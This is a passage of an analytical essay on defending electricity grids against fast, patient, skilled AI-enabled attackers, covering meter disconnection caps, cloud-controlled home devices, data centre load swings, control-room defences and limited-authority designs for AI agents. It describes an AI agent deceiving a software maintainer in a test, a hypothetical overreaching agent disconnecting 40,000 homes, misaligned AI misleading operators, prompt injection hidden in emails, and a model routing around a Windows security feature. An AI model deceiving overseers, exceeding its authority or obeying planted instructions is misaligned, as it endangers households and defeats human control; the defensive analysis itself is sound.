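In the United States, no national company counts the commands a utility sends to its meters. The federal reliability rules don't cover local distribution, so a utility and its state regulator largely decide how many homes the utility can switch off at once. The advantage of keeping utilities' systems separate is that a break-in at one head-end doesn't reach the others. Anderson and Fuloria saw a similar benefit in variety, since six British suppliers and three makes of meter gave eighteen possible combinations, and an error or attack might affect only some of them. Britain's central network reduces that separation but provides a check that each supplier would otherwise have to do for itself.

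A tight cap on remote disconnections would probably be hardest for India, whose national programme aims to install about 250 million prepaid smart meters. Where the central system tracks customers' credit, it has to send a disconnection command each time someone runs out. If a million customers each ran out once a month, the utility would need about 33,000 disconnections a day. A cap of 10,000 a day would block most of them, but a cap of 10,000 every ten minutes wouldn't. The problem is avoided if the meter itself tracks credit and disconnects the supply, because the central system then doesn't routinely need to disconnect so many people.

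### Faster, more patient and more skilled attackers

An AI that attacked a head-end could work faster than a human intruder and wait for months without getting bored. It might also understand the system better than the people defending it. The table gives a judgement of how well each safeguard would stand up to these advantages.

| Safeguard | Against a faster attacker | Against a more patient one | Against a more skilled one |
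|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Strong | Strong while the key stays secret | Depends on how well its owner guards it |
| Quarantine and human review | Strong, because commands wait for a person | Fair; staff may become careless | Weaker; the attacker may deceive them |
| Command count in software | Strong | Limits the harm done each day | Depends on the computer that does the counting |
| Rate limit in separate hardware | Strong | Limits the harm done each day | Strong, if changing it requires people on site |
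| Fourteen days' notice | Strong | Fair; customers have to read it | Fair; customers can still complain |
| Backup keys | They help afterwards | They help afterwards | They help if the meters still accept commands |

Speed is the easiest of an AI's advantages to remove, because the system can limit how many switching commands it sends in a given period. An AI agent may prepare a million commands in a second, but if the system allows only 10,000 every ten minutes, the rest have to wait. The delay gives people time to react, which they can do within an hour but not within a second.

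An attacker's skill is harder to deal with, because many safeguards depend on the defender outwitting the attacker. A reviewer who reads quarantined commands has to judge whether the explanation for them is true. Human review can work. During AISI's test, an agent tried to deceive a software maintainer, who refused its code, but that was one person looking at one request. A supplier's employee with thousands of quarantined commands to review and a convincing message from the billing department might be less careful.

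A rate limit in separate hardware doesn't depend on anyone detecting the attacker's deception. The device could hold the only copy of a key required to disconnect meters, and use it to approve at most 10,000 disconnections every ten minutes. The limit would be the same whether the requests came from an honest employee, a thief or an AI far more intelligent than the engineers who built the device. Anderson and Fuloria's regulator would be limited in the same way, because her key is inside a machine that allows only a few thousand takeovers a day. The companies can change DCC's thresholds by sending a file, which makes the thresholds more flexible but also more dependent on people and ordinary computers.

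A hardware device that limits disconnections will enforce the wrong limit if its design has an error, so somebody has to be able to repair or replace it. It also covers only the disconnections that go through it, so it can't undo faulty software that the meters have already installed. A similar limit on how many meters can activate a new software version each day would stop one bad update from disabling all of them before anyone had seen its effects.

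The overreaching agent that switches off 40,000 homes is a simpler case. The cap would limit it to 10,000 homes in the first ten minutes, and it would need forty minutes to switch off all of them. With a quarantine threshold of 3,000 a day, the other 37,000 homes would keep their power until someone at the supplier reviewed the list and had a chance to question what the agent was doing.

### What the limits cost

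The biggest drawback is that meters can no longer be used for emergency load shedding. When a power station fails, the grid may need to shed hundreds of megawatts of demand within seconds. Britain's relays cut off 973 megawatts in August 2019. Under the cap, the meters in the hypothetical grid could shed only 10 megawatts every ten minutes, so they would need more than 16 hours to shed that much.

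The limit hardly matters in sudden failures, because relays at substations already cut off supply without sending messages to individual homes. It matters more in a shortage that lasts for days, when a utility might want to share the cuts fairly instead of repeatedly disconnecting the same streets. The utility could ask for a higher limit, and the system could require approval from both the supplier and the grid operator. But if the higher limit is ready for use at any time, anyone who gains control of both organisations can use it too. Anderson and Fuloria had a similar worry, that the keys for mass disconnection might already be in every meter in a time of scarcity.

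They thought utilities shouldn't use compulsory disconnection to reduce demand. Instead, a supplier could write to households that had agreed to an interruptible tariff and raise their price from 15 to 150 pence a kilowatt-hour for two hours. A family using 1 kilowatt throughout would pay £3 instead of 30 pence. Most would turn things off or use a battery if they had one, and a family that badly needed power could still have it.

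Part of their argument was that households could use cheaper batteries if suppliers raised prices during shortages instead of cutting the power. A household that might lose power completely needs a backup that starts instantly and never fails, like the equipment in a data centre. If power is still available at a high price, the household can return to the mains when its battery runs down. A utility that doesn't manage shortages by switching off meters also has no reason to keep a command ready that can switch off a million homes.

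Raising prices reduces demand less predictably than switching off meters, because a utility can't know in advance how many families will respond, and in an emergency it may not have time to find out. A tenfold price also hurts people who can't reduce their use, such as someone with medical equipment at home, and it would use up a prepayment customer's credit ten times as fast. A utility would need to exempt such customers and cap the price. A false price signal sent to a million homes might result in a million wrong bills, which the supplier could correct afterwards.

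The other safeguards mostly require time and staff. New tenants may wait for their power, supplier staff have to sort through false alarms, and the companies have to practise for an attack that may never happen. This burden is modest for a supplier that needs a few thousand disconnections a day, but it grows quickly for one that wants to manage the whole evening peak by switching homes off. Such a supplier would do better to change its plan than to loosen the cap.

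## Switchable equipment outside the meter system

A cap on meter commands doesn't affect a home battery that receives commands from its manufacturer over the internet. Many solar inverters, batteries, car chargers, heat pumps and thermostats now connect this way, and whoever controls the company's account can switch thousands of them without using a head-end. Large data centres are a separate problem because they can disconnect from the grid within seconds. In July 2026, a group of them did so on a scale that no known cyberattack has matched.

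### Who can switch what

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels or a battery into the alternating current the grid uses. Its manufacturer usually runs a cloud service that shows customers how much power they are producing and sends software updates to the device. The manufacturer can often use the same connection to turn the inverter down or off. Aggregators use similar services to control many customers' devices as a group, and they sell the combined change in supply or demand to a grid operator or on the electricity market.

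Several companies may be able to switch the same device. For example, the carmaker, the charger's manufacturer or the energy supplier can stop a car from charging. The table gives typical device sizes and roughly how many devices would have to act together to change the grid's balance by 1 gigawatt (GW), assuming all are running.

| Device | Who can usually switch it remotely | Typical power | Devices for a 1 GW change |
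|---|---|---|---|
| Home solar inverter | Manufacturer, installer, sometimes an aggregator | 4 kW in full sun | 250,000 |
| Home battery | Manufacturer, energy supplier or aggregator | 5 kW | 100,000, going from charging to discharging |
| Grid battery | The owner's operator or trading company, and often the manufacturer | 50 MW | 10, going from charging to discharging |
| Car charger | Manufacturer, carmaker, energy supplier or aggregator | 7 kW | 143,000 |
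| Heat pump | Manufacturer or aggregator | 2 kW | 500,000 |
| Thermostat running an air conditioner | Manufacturer, utility or aggregator | 3 kW | 333,000 |

A home battery can switch from drawing 5 kilowatts to supplying 5, which has as much effect on the grid as switching off about thirty average British homes through their meters. A country could therefore secure its meters well and still leave attackers an easier way to disturb the grid.

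Companies rarely publish how much power their accounts can switch. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025), a study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, cites a projection that the United States would have about 380 GW of distributed energy resources in 2025. These are solar panels, batteries and other equipment connected mostly to local lines. If one manufacturer's cloud service controlled 1% of that capacity, a single account could switch 3.8 GW.

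### Why one supplier's devices fail together

Unlike a storm, which damages equipment in one area, a fault in a cloud service can affect every device that depends on it, regardless of location. These devices run the same software, trust the same signing keys and install the same updates. Stockton warns that attackers who exploited a widely shared flaw could halt production from small generators in several American regions at once.

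Reuters reported in May 2025 that somebody in China had remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers. Reuters couldn't establish how many inverters stopped working. The case shows that someone can use a supplier's connection to switch off customers' equipment, but not that they could black out a region this way.

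An overreaching AI agent could also cause trouble with commands that each look sensible. Suppose an aggregator's agent schedules 100,000 idle home batteries to start charging at 2 am, when electricity becomes cheap. Demand then jumps by 500 megawatts all at once, even though no customer has lost power and every battery is working normally.

Stockton also argues for spreading equipment out. An attacker would face far more targets with millions of small generators than with a few large power stations, and advanced batteries might help restart a grid after a blackout. This is a good argument as long as the devices can work independently. The United States has more than five million solar installations, but if most of them depended on a handful of cloud services, an attacker would need to break into only those few companies. Stockton finds that most states have no mandatory cybersecurity rules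 for this equipment, and that aggregators typically have little or no cybersecurity expertise.

### How many batteries would it take?

The most alarming estimates come from Centrii, a vendor that helps energy companies assess their cyber risk. In August 2026, it modelled coordinated attacks on large batteries. According to Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026), Centrii found that compromising 29% of Britain's battery capacity, or around 400 units, could cause a nationwide outage. In Texas, compromising 5.4% of the fleet, or around 1,500 units, could destabilise the grid. Centrii estimated the damage at £2 billion to £10 billion in Britain and $12 billion to $65 billion in Texas, and gave a 92% chance of a major attack within five years.

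Centrii has an interest in these figures, but there are other reasons to treat them with caution. They imply about 1,400 units in Britain and 28,000 in Texas. That is a twentyfold difference, so "unit" probably means different things in the two estimates. The 92% comes from 10,000 runs of a simulation, but repeated runs don't make its assumptions about attackers more accurate.

The Texas grid operator holds 2,700 megawatts in reserve. Switching 5.4% of the state's batteries from full discharge to full charge would exceed that reserve only if the whole fleet were larger than about 25,000 megawatts. A smaller fleet might be enough if the batteries supplied part of the reserve, because the same command would then create a shortage and remove some of the reserve needed to cover it.

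That double effect is the strongest point in Centrii's favour. Maksud and Lakshminarayana's finding that fast batteries steady the British grid assumes that the batteries do what the operator wants. Centrii's chief executive says attackers could make batteries charge or discharge together, or respond late, and that the resulting cascade would take less than two minutes. Huang and colleagues' reassuring results also came from single changes in demand, not from attackers controlling the reserves. The battery study's percentages are best treated as rough warnings until someone without a product to sell repeats it on a detailed grid model.

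### Data centres that leave the grid together

On 22 July 2026, a routine disturbance on the transmission network caused data centres drawing nearly 3.9 GW to switch from the grid to their own generators at about the same time. PJM (2026), which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, calls this the largest such transfer in its history. The event affected voltage and frequency across the whole eastern grid, but PJM's control room managed it safely.

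Data centres can switch to backup power at the same time without an attack. When lightning strikes a line, for example, the voltage nearby dips for a fraction of a second until relays clear the fault. Most equipment keeps running, but a data centre's backup system may treat the dip as the start of an outage and take over. Many data centres have similar equipment with similar settings, so one brief fault can trigger all their backup systems.

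Sudden drops in demand from data centres have been growing. In 2024, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected together. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory standards, likened this to a large nuclear plant suddenly coming online. In February 2025, another fault led data centres to cut their demand by 1,800 megawatts, Utility Dive reports. According to the American Public Power Association, there were two drops of more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025 and many of more than 100.

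The July event affected the grid about as much as switching off nearly four million homes that each use 1 kilowatt. It is better evidence than any simulation that a very large grid can survive such a loss. A smaller grid might not cope as well. In Maksud and Lakshminarayana's model of Britain, the same 3.9 GW would be almost a tenth of demand.

NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) includes a draft of the alert that it planned to send to grid companies on 4 May. It was only the third alert NERC had prepared at its highest level. Planning studies had failed to predict the losses, and grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites. The draft lists seven "essential actions", such as studying these sites' effects every year, recording how they behave during faults and setting up communication between them and control rooms. None was mandatory, and NERC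 addressed them to grid companies because data centres weren't yet registered with it.

Federal regulators then decided that voluntary timetables were too uncertain. In *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued six days before the July event, FERC gave NERC until 31 December to file mandatory standards. Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reports that the draft that passed an industry ballot in October covers computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100,000 volts or above. NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

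PJM wants to require new sites of that size to stay connected through brief voltage dips and frequency changes, starting on 16 January 2027. Existing sites would have at least a year to comply. PJM says such a rule would have reduced the effects of the July event. PJM already serves about 10 GW of these sites and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030, so the same fault could trigger a much larger loss if nothing changed.

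### When computing demand swings

A data centre can also disturb the grid while it stays connected. Training a large AI model alternates between heavy calculation and waiting for data, so the site's power demand can rise and fall. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that such swings can "cause physical damage" to grid infrastructure, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

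*Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes in customers' power demand cancel out at data centres that rent computers to many customers. Engineers had expected them to, so they worried less about these sites. In the paper's model, which was based on measurements of real hardware, a site's demand swung by 12% of its average when many jobs shared the work evenly. When three large jobs made up 40% of demand, it swung by 29%, even though nobody was coordinating them.

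They also considered a customer who deliberately made rented computers raise and lower their power use together. With permission, they ran a small version on one of the world's twenty largest supercomputers and measured the supply voltage in a laboratory about a kilometre away. The voltage swung by only 0.2 volts. The team had only a small share of the machine, which also has batteries and flywheels to smooth its demand. The test shows that a customer's computing can measurably affect the voltage outside the building. They found the larger dangers, including strain on generators' controls, in simulations.

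*Bit2Watt* (2026) describes a related threat, in which a data centre's paying customer runs jobs that cause much faster power fluctuations, which could disturb nearby solar and battery equipment. Alexakis and colleagues think a data centre's own power electronics would absorb most fluctuations that fast before they reached the wider grid.

Alexakis and colleagues propose that data centres watch for swings in their total power demand, trace them to the jobs responsible and shift the timing of those jobs so that the swings cancel. This slows the computing a little. The method works for accidental swings as well as attacks, which is useful because an inefficient training job and a malicious one can look the same. It would also counter swings that an AI agent caused by mistake while scheduling a data centre's work.

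### The rules so far

Britain has gone furthest in regulating when devices switch on and off. Its Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time, normally up to ten minutes, before they respond to a signal to start or stop. The owner can override the delay. The Energy Act 2023 also lets the government require a licence for companies that control customers' demand remotely. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would extend the security rules for essential services to companies that can control 300 megawatts or more, about as much as 43,000 cars draw when charging at once. Six companies just below the threshold could together control nearly 1,800 megawatts, which would matter if they all used the same cloud provider.

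European Union law focuses on the security of companies and products. The NIS2 directive covers firms that provide aggregation, demand response or energy storage, though it generally exempts small ones. Since August 2025, internet-connected radio equipment, including inverters with Wi-Fi, has had to meet basic security requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act adds broader requirements for connected products from December 2027. Lithuania goes further. Since May 2025, it has barred suppliers based in countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts.

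The newest American rules depend mainly on where equipment comes from. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorising new foreign-made inverters with a remote connection, which keeps new models off the American market. In August it narrowed the rule to inverters that work with the grid, but included those that can have a communications part added later (Troutman Pepper Locke, *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters*, 2026). Owners don't have to remove inverters already installed (Martin, *Foreign Inverter Ban*, 2026).

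*It Happened* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stoel Rives, points out a weakness in the FCC's rule. A foreign manufacturer can apply for an exemption by disclosing its owners and suppliers and committing to build factories in the United States. It can't qualify by showing that nobody could take over its inverters, because the process includes no software check. Moving production may reduce a foreign government's influence over a manufacturer, but it does little to stop a thief or an AI agent from using an American manufacturer's account.

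The White House's executive order of 26 August, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), could reach further. It covers grid-connected inverters and batteries, along with their software and remote access, and lets the energy secretary order owners to isolate or replace equipment they already have. But Stoel Rives' *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* (2026) notes that the order bans nothing until the secretary rules on particular equipment, which the secretary hadn't done when the firm wrote. Detailed rules are due in late December, though only "as needed".

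Lawyers disagree about whether the order covers home equipment. In *Trump Bans More Power Equipment*, Norton Rose Fulbright reads it as excluding distributed energy and anything that connects only to local lines. Stoel Rives thinks the order leaves open whether batteries are covered, because it names them without saying how they must be connected.

### Where a rate limit could go

A limit built into the device works no matter what commands the company's account sends. If 143,000 British chargers each wait a random time of up to ten minutes before stopping, the grid loses 1 GW of demand at about 1.7 MW a second instead of all at once. A software update could remove this delay, so manufacturers would also need a daily limit on updates, as with meters.

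A random delay seems a poor fit for batteries, which are valuable to the grid because they can respond within half a second. But a battery can measure the grid's frequency itself, so it can react without an outside command. A manufacturer could let it respond instantly to its own measurements but only slowly to instructions from the internet. The grid would still get the fast response, and an attacker with the account could change the battery's output only gradually. The settings that control the automatic response would need the same protection, since an attacker could change them to make the battery's response harm the grid.

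An aggregator could cap how many megawatts its commands can change each minute, ideally using separate hardware that its ordinary staff and AI agents can't adjust. Britain's planned licence would be a good place to require this. For large batteries and data centres, the grid company can set a limit in the connection agreement and enforce it with equipment at the site. PJM intends to develop limits on how quickly data centres' demand may change, but its November proposal doesn't include them.

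Nobody can count the commands that manufacturers send to household devices. Most British meter commands pass through DCC, but a command to an inverter travels over the ordinary internet, usually encrypted, from the manufacturer's servers to the customer's router. The grid operator can't see it, and a manufacturer abroad may have no licence that a regulator could withdraw. When several companies can switch devices in the same homes, no one adds up their commands. The operator's first sign may be a change in grid frequency, after the devices have acted.

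## Protecting control centres and restoring power

A utility has far more say over its own control centre than over the inverters on its customers' roofs. It decides which networks connect to the centre, who can log in and how a substation responds to a command. But the American cybersecurity agency CISA tells operators to plan for a conflict in which attackers already have some access to their operational technology, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A utility therefore needs defences that still work once an intruder is inside, and a way to restore power if those defences fail.

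### The defences in the order an intruder meets them

The simplest defence is to connect less equipment to the internet. This works even if nobody notices an attack, because an outsider can't log in to a controller that no outside network reaches. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) lists this first among its recommendations. AI attack tools try more organisations and more routes into each, so they are more likely than human hackers to find a forgotten supplier portal. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, describes attacks that quickly combine several minor mistakes to gain full control of a system. The FBI therefore advises fixing mistakes that lie on a path to critical systems first, instead of working down a general list by severity.

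An intruder who gets into the office network should find no easy way across to the control network. *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber agency (the Australian Signals Directorate) and its foreign partners, counts two networks as physically separate only if they share no active equipment, such as routers or servers. It calls software partitions on shared equipment "minimally effective". Some shared equipment is easy to overlook, such as an office server that the control room uses to set its clocks or check passwords. Cutting the link to that server could stop the control room from working properly.

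Many grids can't fully separate their control networks from outside networks, because commands to distant substations travel over a telephone company's lines. The Australian agency tells operators to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device, since it doesn't trust the encryption built into control equipment.

Separation works even if nobody detects the attacker. A utility may also want to cut its remaining links during an attack, but it needs a warning to do so. In the Australian agency's example, a fictitious transmission company first blocks remote workers from the control systems and then blocks staff connecting from its own offices. Next it cuts every link between the office and control networks, followed by the less important links to other utilities. Complete isolation comes last. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step.

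An AI attacker leaves little time to respond. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model went from the network's edge to the industrial controls in about 16 minutes. Many companies would need longer than that to get the right managers on a call. The FBI recommends automating basic containment, such as cancelling stolen logins and isolating infected computers, and having people review it afterwards. This seems right for the first steps of the Australian plan, but a person should probably decide whether to isolate completely. Complete isolation interrupts the data that utilities exchange with the grid operator, so an attacker who could trigger it with a false alarm would make the grid harder to run.

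The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 used valid login details. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, makes a stolen password much less useful. In April, CISA (2026) and other American agencies published a guide to applying "zero trust" to operational technology. Zero trust means checking every user and device, even those already inside the network. Identity checks like these stop a thief even if nobody notices the theft, but they don't stop an authorised employee or AI agent from misusing its access.

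The FBI warns that attackers increasingly steal the logins that programs use. It recommends replacing permanent logins with tokens that expire quickly and allow only one task. Quick expiry helps less against an AI that can use a token seconds after finding it, so limiting each token to one task matters more.

A data diode is a link that carries information in only one direction. It might have a light transmitter at the control-room end of a fibre and only a receiver at the office end. Office staff can watch the grid's measurements, but nobody can send a command back through that link, however fast or skilled. But much software needs a reply to each message, and the Australian agency warns that a badly installed diode can disrupt operations. A control centre must also receive some information from outside, such as the grid operator's instructions, so it can't put a diode on every link.

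If an intruder reaches a substation's controls, protective relays can still prevent damage. Engineers can change the settings of many modern relays over a network, which saves them a journey but could let an intruder change them too. The attackers in Kyiv in 2016 tried to disable relays. A utility can prevent this by making every change require a physical switch at the substation, but it then has to send a crew whenever settings need updating. If it had 400 substations and each crew could visit two a day, one round of changes would take 200 crew-days.

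Locked relays prevent an intruder's commands from destroying equipment, however quickly they are sent, because the relays don't accept instructions over the network. The intruder could still open breakers with ordinary commands, but customers might then lose power for hours instead of waiting months for a new transformer.

The last defence is staff who can run a substation by hand. They can restore power without knowing who attacked. They first have to switch the substation to local control, so that nobody can reopen the breakers remotely. Ten crews spending an hour at each substation would take about six hours to cover sixty. That is slow, but an attacker can't do much to stop it over a network. The main danger is that a utility that has automated everything will no longer have enough people who know how to run substations by hand.

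### Flaws that have to wait for a fix

An office computer can install an update overnight, but the controller of a running power station may have to wait for the next planned shutdown, because a faulty update could stop the plant or make it unsafe. Engineers also have to test the update on similar equipment first, and some old devices no longer get updates at all.

Suppose a station shuts down for maintenance once a year and a manufacturer announces a flaw at a random time. The fix waits six months on average for the next shutdown. If attackers need a month to learn how to use the flaw, the station is exposed for about five months. If AI lets them do it in a day, the station is exposed for nearly six. The attackers' speed makes little difference here because the wait for a shutdown is usually much longer than the time they need.

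If people find ten flaws a year in a station's equipment and each stays open for six months, five are open at any time. If AI triples the rate of discovery, fifteen are open. Finding flaws faster can therefore leave a utility worse off for a while, even if the people finding them want to help, unless the utility also gets better at fixing or blocking them.

When a utility can't install a fix for a security flaw soon, CISA advises it to consider removing the device or protecting it another way. For example, a filter in front of a controller could block the type of message that exploits the flaw. If the station has main and standby controllers, engineers may be able to update the standby, switch over to it and then update the main one.

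Isolation makes an unpatched flaw harder to reach, but the Australian agency warns that isolated systems fall behind on updates and that outside experts see less of what is happening in them. Staff also have to carry files across on memory sticks, which may be infected, and the computers that scan the sticks may be out of date. Where complete isolation isn't possible, the agency recommends being able to rebuild vital systems quickly from scratch.

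POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), contributed by Siemens Energy, contrasts the 15 minutes in which AI can exploit a flaw with the months a utility takes to recover. Siemens Energy sells to utilities, so it has a reason to stress the gap. Still, a utility can do more about its recovery time than about the speed of its attackers, which it can't control.

### AI on the defenders' side

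Defenders can use AI to attack copies of their own systems. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes one such project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 software tools and told it to reproduce known kinds of cyberattack on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimates that reconstructing an attack this way took three hours instead of several weeks.

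The time saved matters because defenders need to repeat an attack after each change to see whether the change worked. If each repeat takes weeks, they will test only a few changes a year. At three hours each, they could test several in a week. But the result measures only how quickly the laboratory could reproduce an attack, not how many weaknesses anyone fixed or whether a real plant became safer.

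In one run, a tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known method without being told to. This would help an attacker as much as a tester. The work dates from the summer of 2025, and newer models are much more capable.

In 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* reports that the programme offered $100 million in credits to the US government and more than 150 companies. Those organisations got a large head start, but CSIS doesn't say how many of them run power grids. The United States has thousands of utilities, many of them small, so most would have to benefit through safer products from their suppliers.

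CSIS is uneasy that Anthropic kept most of the flaws it found private, because other organisations can't protect themselves against flaws they don't know about. But publishing them all would also inform attackers, and a fix may take months to reach grid equipment. Telling the manufacturer first and publishing later is a reasonable compromise for office software, but the usual delay before publication may be too short for equipment that utilities update once a year.

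The FBI recommends that organisations test their networks continuously with automated tools, since occasional manual tests measure resistance only to attackers who work at human speed. Grid operators should run the automated tests on a copy of their network, because unexpected messages can disrupt live industrial equipment.

### Where utilities already use AI

Most AI in the power industry does work far removed from operating breakers. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 70% of grid operators used AI to manage and plan their equipment and 54% used it to develop the grid. Only 23% used it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. Operators were sceptical about relying on AI for critical decisions and preferred to use it for advice.

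Some of these tools come close to controlling the grid. A power line can safely carry more power on a cool, windy day than on a hot, still one, and AI can estimate the safe limit from the weather. This could reduce congestion on American lines, which CSIS estimates costs more than $20 billion a year. But even without control of any breakers, an AI that set a limit too high could lead operators to overload a line while believing it was safe.

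Other tools help in the control room itself. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* describes a system that sorts alarms and runs on the operator's own computers rather than an outside cloud service. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). OATI, which sells software to the industry, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* on a 2026 panel where the California grid operator and others discussed what they had learned from using such tools. OATI thinks AI could help because operators now handle more data, often with less experience than their predecessors.

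Sorting alarms is useful, but an AI that ranked an urgent alarm as unimportant would have much the same effect as the software bug that silenced Ohio's alarms in 2003.

### Advice and control

An AI that advises can cause an outage only if a person follows its bad advice, while an AI that switches equipment can cause one before anybody has seen its decision. Limiting the AI to advice is therefore much safer, as long as the person really checks it. If an AI gives an operator 200 recommendations a day and 99% are right, the operator has to catch two bad ones among 198 good ones, and after a few weeks may approve nearly everything.

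Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the main official guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It concludes that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". These models can invent plausible but false information, and operators who depend on them may lose the skills they need when the AI fails. The agencies advise utilities to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, and to keep conventional automation or manual control ready to take over.

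Under the guidance, the utility should also send copies of its measurements out to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent route into the control network. It should log what the AI received and did under an identity that no person or other machine shares. An expert quoted by Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, believes most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. A New York audit of utilities' use of AI cited a risk in their "growing dependency" on it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

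An AI that reads outside documents might also follow instructions that somebody has hidden in an invoice or a customer's email. The FBI therefore recommends building such tools so that they cannot change records or settings unless a person has checked the change. For a utility, this would mean that an AI that reads suppliers' emails shouldn't also be able to switch any equipment.

None of this guidance is binding. In October 2026, American agencies added ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that go wrong, from preparing for an incident to reporting it (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

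### Should an AI agent be able to open a breaker?

In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, Tom Alrich argues against doing so because a language model is too complex for anyone to audit fully. A utility therefore can't establish beforehand that an agent will never hallucinate an emergency and switch off a line. If an agent does this once, the supplier can't be sure of having fixed the cause. Alrich thinks the grid needs complete certainty, and he opposes proposals to give agents the same access as vetted and trained staff.

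Complete certainty is too strict a test for an AI agent, because relays and people sometimes open the wrong breaker too, and the N-1 rule normally keeps such a mistake from spreading. But an agent is harder to test than a relay, because it may respond to anything it reads, while a relay responds to a few measurements and engineers can test it against nearly every case that matters. If fifty control rooms used the same model, the same mistake could also happen in all of them on the same day, and the N-1 rule doesn't protect a grid against that.

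An agent is most useful for problems that develop over several minutes or hours, such as a line that will overload by evening, and there is usually time to ask a person before acting on them. The main argument for letting an agent act alone is speed. The Spanish cascade of 2025, for example, unfolded in seconds, too fast for anyone to approve a response. However, relays already handle events that fast, and CISA warns that AI systems may not respond quickly enough for some control tasks.

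The case for letting an agent act alone is stronger for small, local faults. If a tree brings down a line, opening one breaker and closing another may restore power to most of the street. An agent might handle an unusual layout better than fixed rules would, and a mistake would affect only a few hundred homes. Even then, closing a breaker needs stricter checks than opening one, because it could kill a crew working on the line.

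Alrich reads the American cybersecurity rules for the bulk grid as not applying to an AI that advises someone with authority over the grid's controls, because the rules cover systems that can affect the grid within fifteen minutes. He thinks such an AI is safe unless people follow it blindly. That exception is bigger than he suggests, since CISA's guidance treats overreliance as one of the main risks. An operator who accepts an AI's advice within a minute gives it nearly as much influence as if it could open the breaker itself.

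### An example of limited authority

Suppose three power lines supply a city, and each can carry 320 megawatts. An AI agent forecasts that the city will draw 690 megawatts this evening, or 230 from each line. That is within the lines' limits, but if one failed, the other two would each have to carry 345 megawatts and would overload. The city has to draw 50 megawatts less for the grid to survive that failure.

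The agent works on a copy of the grid's data and can't log in to the control system. Its proposals go to a separate computer, which runs a short set of rules that engineers have tested and the agent can't change. The computer takes its own measurements from the grid, so the agent can't mislead it with false figures. The agent can act alone only to set the output of the utility's battery between 0 and 10 megawatts, through a channel that accepts only a single number.

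| The agent's proposal | What the fixed logic does | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge the battery at 10 megawatts | Allows it | Nobody |
| Discharge the battery at 30 megawatts and ask a factory to use 20 less, as its contract allows | Passes it on, because the city could then lose one line safely | The control-room operator |
| Disconnect a suburb that uses 50 megawatts | Rejects it unless the operator has declared an emergency | The operator and a supervisor |
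| Open the breaker on one of the three lines | Rejects it, because the other two would overload | Nobody can; engineers review the rejection later |

The second proposal solves the problem without cutting anyone off. The third would solve it too, and an agent aiming only to protect the lines might suggest it first, as the overreaching agent did when it switched off forty thousand homes. The last proposal would cause the overload the agent is supposed to prevent. The logic rejects it whether the agent made a mistake, followed hidden instructions or was trying to cause a blackout.

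The rules should also reject any proposal to close a breaker on a line under repair or to cut off a hospital or waterworks. They should limit the total effect of all proposals in an hour, because several small steps can add up to a large one. If the agent stops responding, the battery returns to ordinary automatic control.

This leaves the operator as the weak point. A misaligned AI could give a convincing explanation for a proposal that passes every rule but leaves the grid poorly prepared for the next day. The operator can catch this only with enough time to think, so the utility should limit how many proposals the agent may send. The rules may also be wrong, or too strict in a situation nobody foresaw, so the operator needs to be able to act without the agent, using the same controls as before it was installed.

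### Restarting a dead grid

Nick Andersen, CISA's acting head, calls major disruptions to critical infrastructure inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). CISA began its own CI Fortify initiative in May 2026. Matthew Rogers, who leads CISA's work on industrial control systems, says the initiative is about what to do when cybersecurity fails (DataBreachToday, 2026, *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios*). CISA tells operators to plan to work in isolation for weeks or even months (TechInformed, *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*).

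After a total blackout, most power stations can't restart on their own, because they need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. If a neighbouring grid still has power, operators can import some. Spain did this in 2025 with help from France and Morocco, and its transmission network was running again after about sixteen hours. Otherwise, operators need a black start, which means restarting the grid without outside power.

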